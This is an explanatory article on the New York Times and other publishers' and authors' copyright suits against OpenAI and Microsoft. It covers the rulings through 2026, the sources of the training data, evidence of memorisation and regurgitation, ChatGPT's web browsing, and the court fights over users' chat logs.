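# The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft, and the related publishers' and authors' suits

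## The suits, the plaintiffs and the claims still in the case

*The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft* is a US copyright lawsuit over the use of newspaper articles to build ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and Copilot, a Microsoft assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. The New York Times Company filed it on 27 December 2023 in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan. Regional newspapers, a nonprofit newsroom, two online publishers and a group of book authors have filed their own suits, which Judge Sidney Stein is now hearing alongside the Times's case as *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. By late November 2026, Stein had decided which claims could proceed, but the main question, whether US law excuses the copying as fair use, was still open.

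### What The Times alleged

In its complaint The New York Times (2023) named Microsoft and a string of OpenAI companies as defendants. It accused them, according to DW's *ChatGPT* (2023), of using millions of its articles without permission to train their models. It also alleged that the chatbots could give the articles back. One example, which appears in the Authors Guild's *New York Times Sues OpenAI and Microsoft for Copyright Infringement*, was a Pulitzer-winning series on lending in New York's taxi industry, long stretches of which ChatGPT reproduced word for word. (The Guild is itself suing OpenAI.)

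The Times's commercial complaint was that the chatbots took away its readers. *The Times Sues OpenAI and Microsoft Over A.I. Use of Copyrighted Work*, by the paper's own reporters Grynbaum and Mac, quoted the charge that the companies "create products that substitute for The Times and steal audiences away from it." A reader who gets the substance of an article from a chatbot has less reason to visit the site, see its advertising or subscribe. The Times similarly complained that the chatbots repeated recommendations from Wirecutter, its product-review site, but left out the links, which earn Wirecutter a commission when readers buy through them.

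Bloomberg's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023) reported that the Times named no sum but put its losses in the billions of dollars. The newspaper also asked for an order that the companies stop training on its content and destroy what they had already gathered, according to a news report that the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) reprinted. OpenAI replied within two weeks that the Times had cherry-picked its examples, and Microsoft later compared the suit to the alarm over recording technology forty years earlier. World IP Review's *New York Times reframes OpenAI suit, sharpens focus on Microsoft* includes both replies in its list of past stories.

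### The technology and the law in outline

In his opinion of 4 April 2025 in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York described the technology as the publishers had alleged it. OpenAI first collects text. One of its datasets, WebText, came from links posted by users of the forum site Reddit; another, Common Crawl, is a third party's copy of much of the web. OpenAI then stores the text, converts it into numbers, shows the model part of an article and adjusts the model's internal settings until it predicts the next word well. This learning stage is called pretraining, though Stein uses the word for the earlier collection of text. The trained model can sometimes reproduce long passages of its training text, which the parties call regurgitation. ChatGPT and Copilot can also search the web when a user asks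 a question and draw on the pages they find. This is called grounding, and the articles it uses need not have been in the training data.

Copyright gives an owner control over copying, distributing, displaying and adapting a work. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes directly, unless a defence applies. The owner must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's protected parts. Copyright does not protect facts or ideas, so a newspaper that reports a fire owns the wording of its report but cannot stop others from reporting the fire.

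Fair use is the defence on which most of the case turns. A court weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original;
2. the nature of the original work (factual writing gets thinner protection than fiction);
3. how much of the work the defendant took;
4. the effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

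A company can also be liable for someone else's infringement. Contributory infringement means helping or encouraging it, and vicarious infringement means profiting from infringement that the company could have controlled.

The publishers' other main claim is under section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law against digital piracy. Section 1202 protects copyright management information, which includes the byline, title, copyright notice and similar data attached to a work. One provision forbids intentionally removing that information, and another forbids distributing copies knowing that it has been removed. Under either provision, the defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that the act would cause or hide an infringement.

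Nearly all the rulings below were made on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks only whether it states a plausible legal claim. A claim that survived such a motion is therefore still unproven. Summary judgment comes later, after the parties have exchanged evidence, and lets a judge decide without a trial where no material fact is in genuine dispute. The two sides reached that stage in September 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

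### The other plaintiffs

The eight Daily News papers, including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 30 April 2024. They made the same claims as the Times (direct, vicarious and contributory copyright infringement, DMCA violations, unfair competition and damage to trademarks) and added a trademark claim under New York law. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit that publishes the magazine *Mother Jones* and produces the radio show *Reveal*, sued both companies in June 2024, claiming only direct and contributory copyright infringement and DMCA violations.

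Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN, Mashable and more than forty other titles, sued only OpenAI, in April 2025. The harm it can claim differs from the Times's because it mostly has no paywall and relies on advertising, licensing and commissions on products its readers buy.

The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued in February 2024 under the DMCA alone. US publishers generally have to register a work before they can sue for copyright infringement, and many online publishers never registered theirs. Section 1202 of the DMCA doesn't require registration. Nieman Lab reported in November 2024 that a new registration rule had come too late for most digital publishers that wanted to sue OpenAI. By then, Judge Jed Rakoff had allowed The Intercept's case to proceed past the motion to dismiss.

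Raw Story and AlterNet, two progressive news sites represented by the same law firm, also sued OpenAI under the DMCA. On 7 November 2024 another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, dismissed their suit for lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have suffered a concrete injury. In McMahon's view, their real complaint was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying, not that it had removed copyright information. Rakoff, ruling on the same provision and much the same facts, had treated the removal as an injury to the author's property, similar enough to ordinary infringement to give the plaintiff standing. Stein agreed with Rakoff in April 2025. No appeals court has settled the disagreement in this litigation, so it could still affect every DMCA claim in the case.

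The Times, the Daily News papers, the Center, Ziff Davis and The Intercept now file jointly as the News Plaintiffs. Novelists and nonfiction writers began suing OpenAI in California and New York in mid-2023, before The Times did. In April 2025 the federal courts brought the suits together in Manhattan for pretrial work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) puts their number at roughly a dozen, and Smith's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* puts it at ten. The writers then filed one proposed class action. These Class Plaintiffs include the Authors Guild and the novelist Paul Tremblay, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025). Stein decides the legal questions for both groups, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence,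 according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

### The April 2025 opinion

Stein's opinion covered the Times, Daily News and Center cases. The defendants had not asked him to dismiss the central claim, that copying articles to train a model is direct infringement. OpenAI argued only that part of the claim was filed too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue from the day they discovered the infringement or should have. OpenAI had built its GPT-2 and GPT-3 datasets in 2019 and 2020, and it pointed to a November 2020 Times article reporting that GPT-3 had learned from nearly a trillion words of blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. Stein did not think the company could tell from one reporter's general description that OpenAI had copied its articles in particular. He left OpenAI free to raise the argument again with evidence.

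The publishers brought the contributory claims as a fallback, to hold the companies liable for helping if the user, rather than OpenAI, infringes when ChatGPT reproduces an article. The defendants objected that nobody had shown a real user doing this, and said they had not known of any such user. Stein ruled that more than 100 pages of sample outputs, together with the allegation of widely publicised cases, were enough to make users' infringement plausible. On knowledge, he applied the New York rule that a defendant is liable if it had reason to know of the infringement. Courts on the West Coast require actual knowledge of specific acts or wilful blindness to them.

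The defendants also invoked the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's video recorder, which protected a device with plenty of lawful uses. Stein distinguished that case because Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, whereas OpenAI answers every prompt, and because a video recorder is not built from the works people copy with it. He thought the dispute was closer to a 1911 case in which a producer had made an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* and sold it for others to exhibit.

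The DMCA claims against OpenAI for removing copyright information went ahead for the Daily News papers and the Center, but not for the Times. The Times argued that OpenAI must have stripped out bylines and notices in training because ChatGPT's outputs lacked them. Stein was unpersuaded, since the outputs were excerpts, and an excerpt can lack a byline that the stored article still has. The Daily News papers and the Center alleged a specific mechanism for the removal. They said OpenAI built WebText with two text-extraction programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that pull out the body of an article and discard the copyright notice around it. All three removal claims against Microsoft failed because the complaints did not connect Microsoft to the removal.

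The distribution claims failed too. Stein read the law as covering complete or nearly complete copies, and the regurgitated passages were fragments, many of which broke off mid-sentence. The Center argued instead that OpenAI had passed copies to Microsoft, relying heavily on a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that "we have the data." Stein found that, in context, Nadella was talking about Microsoft's ability to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Stein dismissed the failed DMCA claims without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could plead them again.

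The court also permanently dismissed two other theories. The Times and the Daily News papers had claimed unfair competition under the "hot news" doctrine, a narrow rule from 1918 against free-riding on a rival's fresh reporting. Federal law overrides state-law claims that merely duplicate copyright, so the publishers had to show that the companies passed off time-sensitive news as their own. They failed because most of the prompts in their own examples named the article or the newspaper or quoted from the text, so whoever typed them knew the source. The Wirecutter version failed for a similar reason, and also because product reviews are not breaking news.

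Finally, Stein dismissed the Center's claim over what it called abridgments, detailed summaries of its articles, usually in bullet points. He found that they differed from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and shared only facts, which copyright does not protect. This is arguably the most consequential part of the opinion for news publishers, because much of what chatbots do with news is summarise it. But the ruling covered only the summaries in one exhibit, and a claim over a summary that closely followed an article's structure and phrasing could still survive.

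The trademark claims survived for now. The Daily News papers alleged that chatbots attached their names to false or shoddy text, and Stein accepted that a century of circulation and several Pulitzer Prizes could make the names famous enough to protect.

### Novels are not news

The authors also claimed that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their copyrights, separately from the training. OpenAI moved to dismiss that claim in July 2025, arguing that the outputs were summaries and that summaries were lawful under the April ruling. At a hearing on 8 October, Stein questioned OpenAI's lawyers about outputs based on George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels, according to Banner Witcoff's *Authors’ Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*. He denied the motion on 27 October 2025.

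The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* explains Stein's reasoning about two ChatGPT outputs, a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. Stein held that a reasonable jury could find both substantially similar to Martin's work because the summary carried over its plot, characters and themes, and the outline reused its setting and characters.

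This ruling differs from April's because copyright protects a novelist's inventions even when they are reworded, whereas a news report without its exact wording is largely facts, which the reporter found but did not invent. The two rulings are therefore consistent. Novelists may object to a paraphrase, but newspapers will usually need an output close to their own sentences, which is why so much of the later fight concerns how often ChatGPT regurgitates text. Stein added that he was expressing no view on whether the outputs were fair use.

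The authors won again the next day, when the court let them keep their claim that OpenAI infringed by downloading pirate libraries, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

### Ziff Davis, Cox and the orders of August 2026

Stein (2025), ruling in *In re OpenAI* on 15 December, dismissed two of Ziff Davis's nine claims outright. One was unjust enrichment, which duplicated copyright. The other concerned robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored the instructions in its file, and argued that this amounted to breaking a digital lock. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, since a crawler can disregard it without decrypting or disabling anything.

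Ziff Davis's DMCA distribution claim fared better than The Times's. Ziff Davis had examples of complete articles without copyright information, both in ChatGPT's answers and in a sample of WebText-related data that OpenAI had published on GitHub under a licence that allowed copying and redistribution. Judge Stein also put Ziff Davis's claims about nine newer models, including o1, o3 and GPT-5, on hold because gathering evidence on them would have delayed everyone.

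The Supreme Court then changed the law on contributory infringement in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider that kept serving customers after more than 160,000 notices of piracy, and the Court reversed on contributory liability. A provider is now liable for its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Knowledge plus material help, which Stein had accepted in April 2025, is not enough.

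OpenAI asked for judgment on the contributory claims of four news companies on 11 June 2026, as Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* records. None of the four defended the old theory, but the Times and the Daily News papers tried to replace it with one based on Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI instead of with users. In their motion, the Daily News papers (2026) proposed to allege that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe and had supplied it with tools tailored to infringement. They argued that the law had only just changed and that they already had the evidence. Nearly all of that evidence is redacted in the public version, so an outsider cannot judge its strength.

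On 6 August 2026, Stein denied the newspapers' motion to amend their contributory infringement claims against Microsoft. They had not shown "good cause" for the change at so late a stage, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026). *Cox* therefore ended the claims about users directly, while the wider theory against Microsoft failed because the newspapers raised it too late. Stein did not decide how the new test would apply to Microsoft's conduct.

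*Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the operative text of both orders issued that day. In the first, Stein dismissed with prejudice (permanently) the contributory claims based on users' infringement, along with the trademark dilution claims that The Times and the Daily News papers had agreed to drop. In the second, he dismissed Ziff Davis's contributory and trademark claims with prejudice, except where they concern the newer models on hold; those he dismissed without prejudice. The text disposes only of claims based on users' infringement, so it does not resolve an older Daily News count that Microsoft materially assisted OpenAI's own infringement. After *Cox*, that count seems to have little legal basis.

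The rulings leave these main claims for summary judgment or trial:

| Plaintiff | Against OpenAI | Against Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| The Times | Direct and vicarious infringement; the DMCA removal claim only if The Times has successfully repleaded it | Direct and vicarious infringement |
| Daily News papers | Direct and vicarious infringement; DMCA removal | Direct and vicarious infringement |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Direct infringement; DMCA removal | Direct infringement |
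| Ziff Davis | Direct infringement; DMCA removal and distribution (newer models on hold) | Not sued |
| The Intercept | DMCA removal | None |
| Class Plaintiffs | Direct infringement by downloading, training and outputs | Direct infringement |

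## How articles and books were copied, and how much can be extracted

Most of the surviving claims are for direct infringement, so the plaintiffs must prove that the defendants copied their works. OpenAI could have copied the same article several times: when it gathered text, when it trained a model on that text, when ChatGPT looked the article up on the web, and when ChatGPT repeated it to a user. According to PPC Land, the publishers' summary judgment brief covers these four stages and a fifth that they redacted, but for now they are seeking judgment on web lookups and outputs only against Microsoft. Almost all the public numbers on the copying come from one side's court filings, most often OpenAI's.

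### Where the articles came from

OpenAI built WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, for GPT-2, and expanded it into WebText2 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's published list of the most common sites in WebText, where the Times's site ranks fifth with 333,160 entries. For WebText2, the complaint relies on an open-source re-creation of the dataset, which contains 209,707 web addresses from the Times, or 1.23 percent of all its sources. A re-creation is good evidence of which sites the original drew on, but weaker evidence that the original contained any particular article.

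WebText2 made up less than 4 percent of the text available for training GPT-3, but OpenAI gave it a weight of 22 percent in the training mix. GPT-3 therefore trained on WebText2 pages more than five times as often as it would have if OpenAI had weighted its datasets by size. The Times argues that this weighting shows OpenAI knew good writing was worth more.

The Times counts more than 66 million records of its content in Common Crawl, a third-party archive of the web. At least 16 million of them are unique, and they come from its news pages, its recipes, Wirecutter and the sports site The Athletic. OpenAI says it used a filtered version of the archive. If the Times counted the whole archive, its figure is an upper limit on how much Times content OpenAI kept from it.

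Many of these articles are behind a paywall. Common Crawl's scraper captures them anyway because it never runs the code that checks for a subscription, according to reporting that PPC Land cites. OpenAI responded in a brief of 23 October 2026 that it had not bypassed any paywalls, that Common Crawl followed its own policy on robots.txt, and that OpenAI had used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' sites, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI's denial about paywalls and the publishers' account could both be true, because OpenAI had no paywall to bypass if Common Crawl's copy already held the full text. How much the blocklist helps OpenAI depends on when OpenAI started using it and on which datasets.

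Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI copied its articles more directly, using a crawler called GPTBot that ignored the publisher's robots.txt files. According to Stein's *Opinion and Order* of December 2025, Ziff Davis also alleges that OpenAI trained its models on outputs that drew on Ziff Davis articles.

OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text collections to researchers, rather than by scraping. The publishers describe this acquisition more openly than any other. The corpus contains more than 1.8 million articles, nearly everything the paper published between January 1987 and June 2007. Its licence allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI replied that it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the corpus. Fine-tuning is additional training after pretraining, usually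 on a much smaller set of text, so the denial does not cover every use OpenAI might have made of the articles.

### Books from Library Genesis

The authors' evidence on how OpenAI got the books is stronger because OpenAI admits the central fact. Library Genesis, or LibGen, is a shadow library, a website that distributes pirated books. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) says that an OpenAI employee downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018 and that two colleagues later downloaded more. The public version omits how many books came from LibGen, but according to one of its headings, OpenAI downloaded millions of books without paying for them.

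OpenAI's staff called the two resulting collections Libgen1 and Libgen2, but in its research paper on GPT-3 the company called them Books1 and Books2. The authors suing OpenAI treat this as concealment. They also say that OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns, and that it has never deleted any other training dataset. According to Law360, a magistrate judge rejected a claim of legal privilege in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over their internal messages about deleted training datasets.

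In its brief in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that it used LibGen books to train GPT-3 in spring 2020 and GPT-3.5 in late 2021. It says that it trained no other model in the case on LibGen downloads, and describes the work as research from long before ChatGPT's release. The authors reply that ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when it launched in November 2022. The dates don't conflict, but they make it hard to separate the research from the product.

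OpenAI trained later models on data from other public websites, including Common Crawl's archive. It accepts that the archive contains at least some of the authors' books, or parts of them. For the purposes of its motion, it does not dispute that it used one or more of the books to pretrain some of its models. The parties therefore disagree mainly about whether copying the books was lawful.

### Counting the articles

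The parties still disagree about how many news articles OpenAI used. The publishers say the defendants infringed their copyright in more than 10.8 million articles. PPC Land reports that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts place only 6.3 million of these in training data, leaving about 4.5 million with no evidence of copying. The Times alone accounts for 6,030,928 of the articles listed by the publishers, published between 1928 and 2024. OpenAI says two-thirds of the Times articles date from before 1981.

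A scraped copy rarely matches the publisher's version exactly, because the paper may have revised the article or the scraper may have picked up a caption. The Times and the Daily News papers therefore ask for judgment only on articles where at least 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share an unbroken run of 16 words. Before comparing the texts, the publishers remove quoted material and all non-letter characters.

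A 600-word article, for example, has 598 overlapping three-word sequences (words one to three, words two to four, and so on). At least 479 of them must appear in the copy. Changing one word usually breaks three sequences, so about forty scattered changes would make the article fail. Requiring a 16-word run helps prevent two reports of the same event from counting as copies just because they share stock phrases. Removing quotations also helps, since several newspapers may print the same statement by a politician.

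Ziff Davis instead counts a copy as exact if 95 percent of the words in one text also appear in the other. For a revised version, the threshold is 80 percent, and the texts must also score above 50 percent on Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so it is weaker evidence of copying than a shared run of 16 words.

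Articles that fall below these thresholds would go to a jury. A match does not establish that the publisher owns the article or has registered it. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI disputes both points for millions of articles.

### Bylines, notices and the DMCA

A saved web page is largely code. The article sits among menus, scripts and hidden fields, any of which may contain the byline or copyright notice. OpenAI explains in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that it ran text-extraction scripts over the raw pages because a model trained on code and layout instructions would mostly generate more of the same. The extraction scripts keep the main block of prose and drop the rest, sometimes including the author's name.

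The DMCA claims depend on whether OpenAI removed this information intentionally. The company argues that removing the notices must have been the purpose, and that knowing they would disappear is not enough. It notes that a 1995 bill would have forbidden people to "knowingly" remove the information, but Congress enacted "intentionally" instead.

OpenAI's main authority is *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a 2026 decision of the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Stein. Shutterstock, an image-hosting platform, allegedly removed the identifying data from every picture users uploaded. OpenAI says the court upheld judgment for Shutterstock because unrebutted evidence suggested that the company mainly wanted to avoid computer viruses and keep personal information from spreading. OpenAI says its own scripts were just as indiscriminate. It also cites *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms*, in which a California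 federal judge dismissed a claim in August 2026 because discarding the less useful parts of a page did not show intent.

*McGucken* is a serious obstacle for the publishers, but they can distinguish it. Shutterstock's reasons were unrelated to infringement, while OpenAI removed the surrounding material to prepare articles for training, which the publishers call infringing. But the removal must also have helped or hidden an infringement, so this argument depends on the larger dispute over whether training was fair use, as OpenAI claims.

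The publishers' second theory is that removing the bylines concealed infringement. They argue that if the bylines had stayed in the training text, ChatGPT would have repeated them along with the articles, and readers would have known whose work they were seeing. OpenAI objects that the publishers' experts ran no experiment to test this. It also says its own expert examined all 68 alleged regurgitations in the parties' opening expert reports and found that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. In the publishers' experiments, the person writing the prompt already had the article. OpenAI's point is weaker when a user asks a general question and gets a newspaper's sentences back. Even then, the publishers need evidence that keeping the bylines would have made a difference, and OpenAI says they have none.

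### How ChatGPT looks up an article

OpenAI introduced web browsing in early 2023 because a trained model has no information about events after its training data ends. The company calls its version of grounding Browse. OpenAI and PPC Land describe the sequence as follows:

1. A user asks a question, such as when the Museum of Modern Art opens today.
2. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and adds context, such as the city and the date.
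3. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, returns links and short snippets from an index that Microsoft's crawler has built.
4. ChatGPT picks the results that seem relevant and requests those pages from their websites.
5. Browse selects a limited excerpt from each page.
6. ChatGPT combines facts from the excerpts into an answer with links to the sources.

OpenAI says that more than 96 percent of the copies the publishers attribute to Browse were only Bing snippets from the third step, and that it never requested the full pages in those cases. It also says the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. If the 96 percent figure is right, less than 4 percent of the alleged copies could have involved full pages. But we can't tell from a percentage how many pages OpenAI fetched, or how closely the answers followed them.

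The New York Times describes much the same process. It alleges that the answers can copy or closely paraphrase an article at length even when the model has not memorised it. A test of memorisation therefore can't settle the claims about Browse.

### Why a model memorises some passages

Without Browse, ChatGPT can't look up articles and relies on its parameters, the internal settings that pretraining has adjusted. OpenAI illustrates pretraining with the words "drink red wine with". The model gives a probability to each possible next word, perhaps 35 percent to "chicken" and 20 percent to "beef". Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this millions of times with different excerpts.

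If the same passage appears repeatedly in the training data, the adjustments push the model towards that exact wording. This is why a model can continue the Gettysburg Address. It may do the same with a newspaper paragraph that hundreds of websites have quoted because, as OpenAI acknowledges, pretraining does not distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted passage.

OpenAI says that the model stores no excerpts and that memorisation is highly atypical. It mainly judges pretraining by how well the model predicts text it has never seen. The Times says that the parameters contain retrievable copies. The Authors Guild and the other authors quote an OpenAI presentation that said the training objective made the models "want to regurgitate" their training text. Each side is right about part of the process. Training rewards the model for predicting the exact next word, and OpenAI hopes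 that the model will learn general patterns along the way.

OpenAI has tried to reduce memorisation since at least 2019. It removes duplicate passages and, since GPT-3, near-duplicates, and it avoids reusing an excerpt until the model has trained on the whole dataset. It also trains finished models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. A final filter compares ChatGPT's answers with stored passages that were easier to extract in OpenAI's tests. The filter covers only part of the training data because checking every answer against all of it would be impractical.

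These measures don't fully address the Times's point about WebText2. If repetition causes memorisation, giving a dataset extra weight should make its contents easier to extract, even after OpenAI has removed the duplicates.

### Tests with prompts written for the purpose

The best-known evidence of memorisation is Exhibit J to the Times's original complaint, which contains one hundred examples from GPT-4 (The New York Times, 2023). For each example, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part of an article and compared the model's continuation with the rest. Some prompts were several paragraphs long, but one, from a 2020 article on the facial recognition company Clearview AI, was seven words long, and GPT-4 continued it for several paragraphs.

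Some copies were imperfect. In the article about taxi loans, GPT-4 dropped the word "signature" from "signature yellow cabs" and left out a passage on the $855 million the city had made from taxis, but it reproduced long stretches on either side. Several paragraphs would not match by coincidence, so such examples are strong evidence that the article, or a copy of it on another site, was in the training data.

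In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of getting these results by manipulating prompts "in order to manufacture forced regurgitation". The Times openly states in the exhibit that the prompts came from the articles. The method is also a little less artificial than OpenAI suggests, since a reader who meets a paywall may well have the opening of the article on the screen. In a separate example in the Times' complaint, ChatGPT quoted the opening of "Snow Fall", a prizewinning 2012 article about an avalanche, to someone who had complained of being shut out by the paywall.

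A better objection is that we can't tell from a hundred successes how many attempts failed. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make the Times hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Those records could show how often the attempts failed.

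OpenAI's expert ran two tests. In the first, he submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs, according to OpenAI. In the second, he tried to force the models to reproduce 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets. More than 9,400 prompts extracted 2.3 percent of the text on average. The first result suggests that asking about an article rarely yields its text. The second test covered too few articles to support strong conclusions about millions, especially if memorisation is concentrated in a small number of widely copied ones.

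Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis searched on a much larger scale, using more than 250 million prompts, models that OpenAI had not released to the public, and settings available only through its API, the interface that software developers use. OpenAI says they extracted some text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works those publishers are suing over, and that the extracted text made up, on average, less than 4.4 percent of the article it came from.

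Those percentages are low, but the number of articles is very large. If the 2.6 percent ceiling held for the Times alone, it would allow for up to 157,000 articles. However, 4.4 percent of a 1,000-word article is only 44 words. The average could also obscure a few articles that the models reproduced at length, as one would expect from some of the examples in Exhibit J.

Percentages are even less informative for books. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue word for word. The longest unbroken passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. That is longer than many newspaper articles, though OpenAI stresses that it is only 0.62 percent of the novel.

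A failed extraction doesn't prove that a work was missing from the training data. A different prompt might have worked, or the model's refusal training or the output filter might have kept a memorised passage from the user. A test of ChatGPT with all its safeguards therefore measures the finished product better than it measures what the underlying model has memorised. The date of an output also matters, because the filter was not always in place. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of outputs from before it introduced the filter. Such records can also help show how often ordinary users receive a publisher's text, which purpose-written prompts cannot show.

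## The dispute over ChatGPT conversation logs

Both sides need OpenAI's output logs, the stored records of what people typed into ChatGPT and how it responded, to show how often ordinary users receive the plaintiffs' text. The News Plaintiffs want to find the chats that repeat their articles. OpenAI wants to count the far larger number that have nothing to do with news, to support its argument that people use ChatGPT for other things. Magistrate Judge Wang accepted both reasons in December 2025, when she held that an entire sample of 20 million conversations was relevant.

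The logs are hard to search because of how OpenAI stores them. It keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. It can search compressed conversations only by a few details, such as date. In a December brief, OpenAI (2025) said that finding every conversation that mentioned The New York Times would require decompressing billions of them.

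### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2024, less than a month after suing, the Times asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. A year later the News Plaintiffs asked the court to order OpenAI to do so. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025), and said it had no way to save only the chats that referred to the publishers' content.

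On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and store separately every output log it was due to erase, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI asked her to reconsider two days later, calling the order an unprecedented violation of privacy, and she refused the next day, as Law360's *OpenAI* reported.

OpenAI objected that people outside the lawsuit had lost control over their conversations, and that keeping so much data was too burdensome. According to MediaPost, the News Plaintiffs replied that OpenAI had admitted to keeping tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business. That is a fair answer about the burden, but a weaker one about privacy, because someone who deletes a chat has asked OpenAI not to keep it.

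The deleted chats mattered because people don't delete at random. Someone who has used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely than most to delete the conversation, and the News Plaintiffs claim that deleted chats are more likely to infringe, according to Ars Technica. If they are right, a sample of surviving chats will undercount regurgitation. A Southern District of New York protocol provided for a test using two samples of five million rows each. OpenAI was to search users' prompts for the publications' names, their domains and the word "paywall". OpenAI carried out a sampling exercise on deletion, but the result is redacted in the public version of the News Plaintiffs' later motion.

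The parties eventually agreed to end the duty, and the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025) released OpenAI from it as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had set aside before that date, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, wherever the user is. Many of these domains appear to belong to small news sites and aggregators, so the publishers may suspect their operators of using ChatGPT to rewrite articles. The agreement did not resolve whether OpenAI had already failed in its general duty to preserve evidence.

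### The 20 million conversation sample

In May 2025 the News Plaintiffs proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but settled for OpenAI's figure. In August they sent a list of the conversations they wanted, which they had chosen using details such as dates, without seeing the text. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and chats from the accounts of ChatGPT's business customers.

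The two sides had agreed on the sample's size, but OpenAI says they had not agreed on who could read it. OpenAI expected to search the 20 million chats and hand over the relevant ones. In October the News Plaintiffs demanded all 20 million and accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement. OpenAI denied that there had been one and proposed to find the relevant chats by searching for specific terms and for strings of words that matched the plaintiffs' works.

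Wang sided with the News Plaintiffs in a Southern District of New York order dated 7 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details and the existing confidentiality order would fail to protect its users. Wang also cited a California case in which music publishers had obtained a full sample of five million records from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its records, and that the California court therefore never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for the full sample.

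In its first objection to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had no bearing on whether ChatGPT's outputs infringed. This figure comes from the News Plaintiffs' estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of chats would be relevant, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in 20 million. OpenAI's proposed search for matching text would probably have found most word-for-word copies among them. But the publishers also wanted to study how ChatGPT delivers news through web searches, how people use it and how often it makes things up, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI slams court order that lets NYT read 20 million complete user chats*. The proposed search would have missed much of the evidence on those questions.

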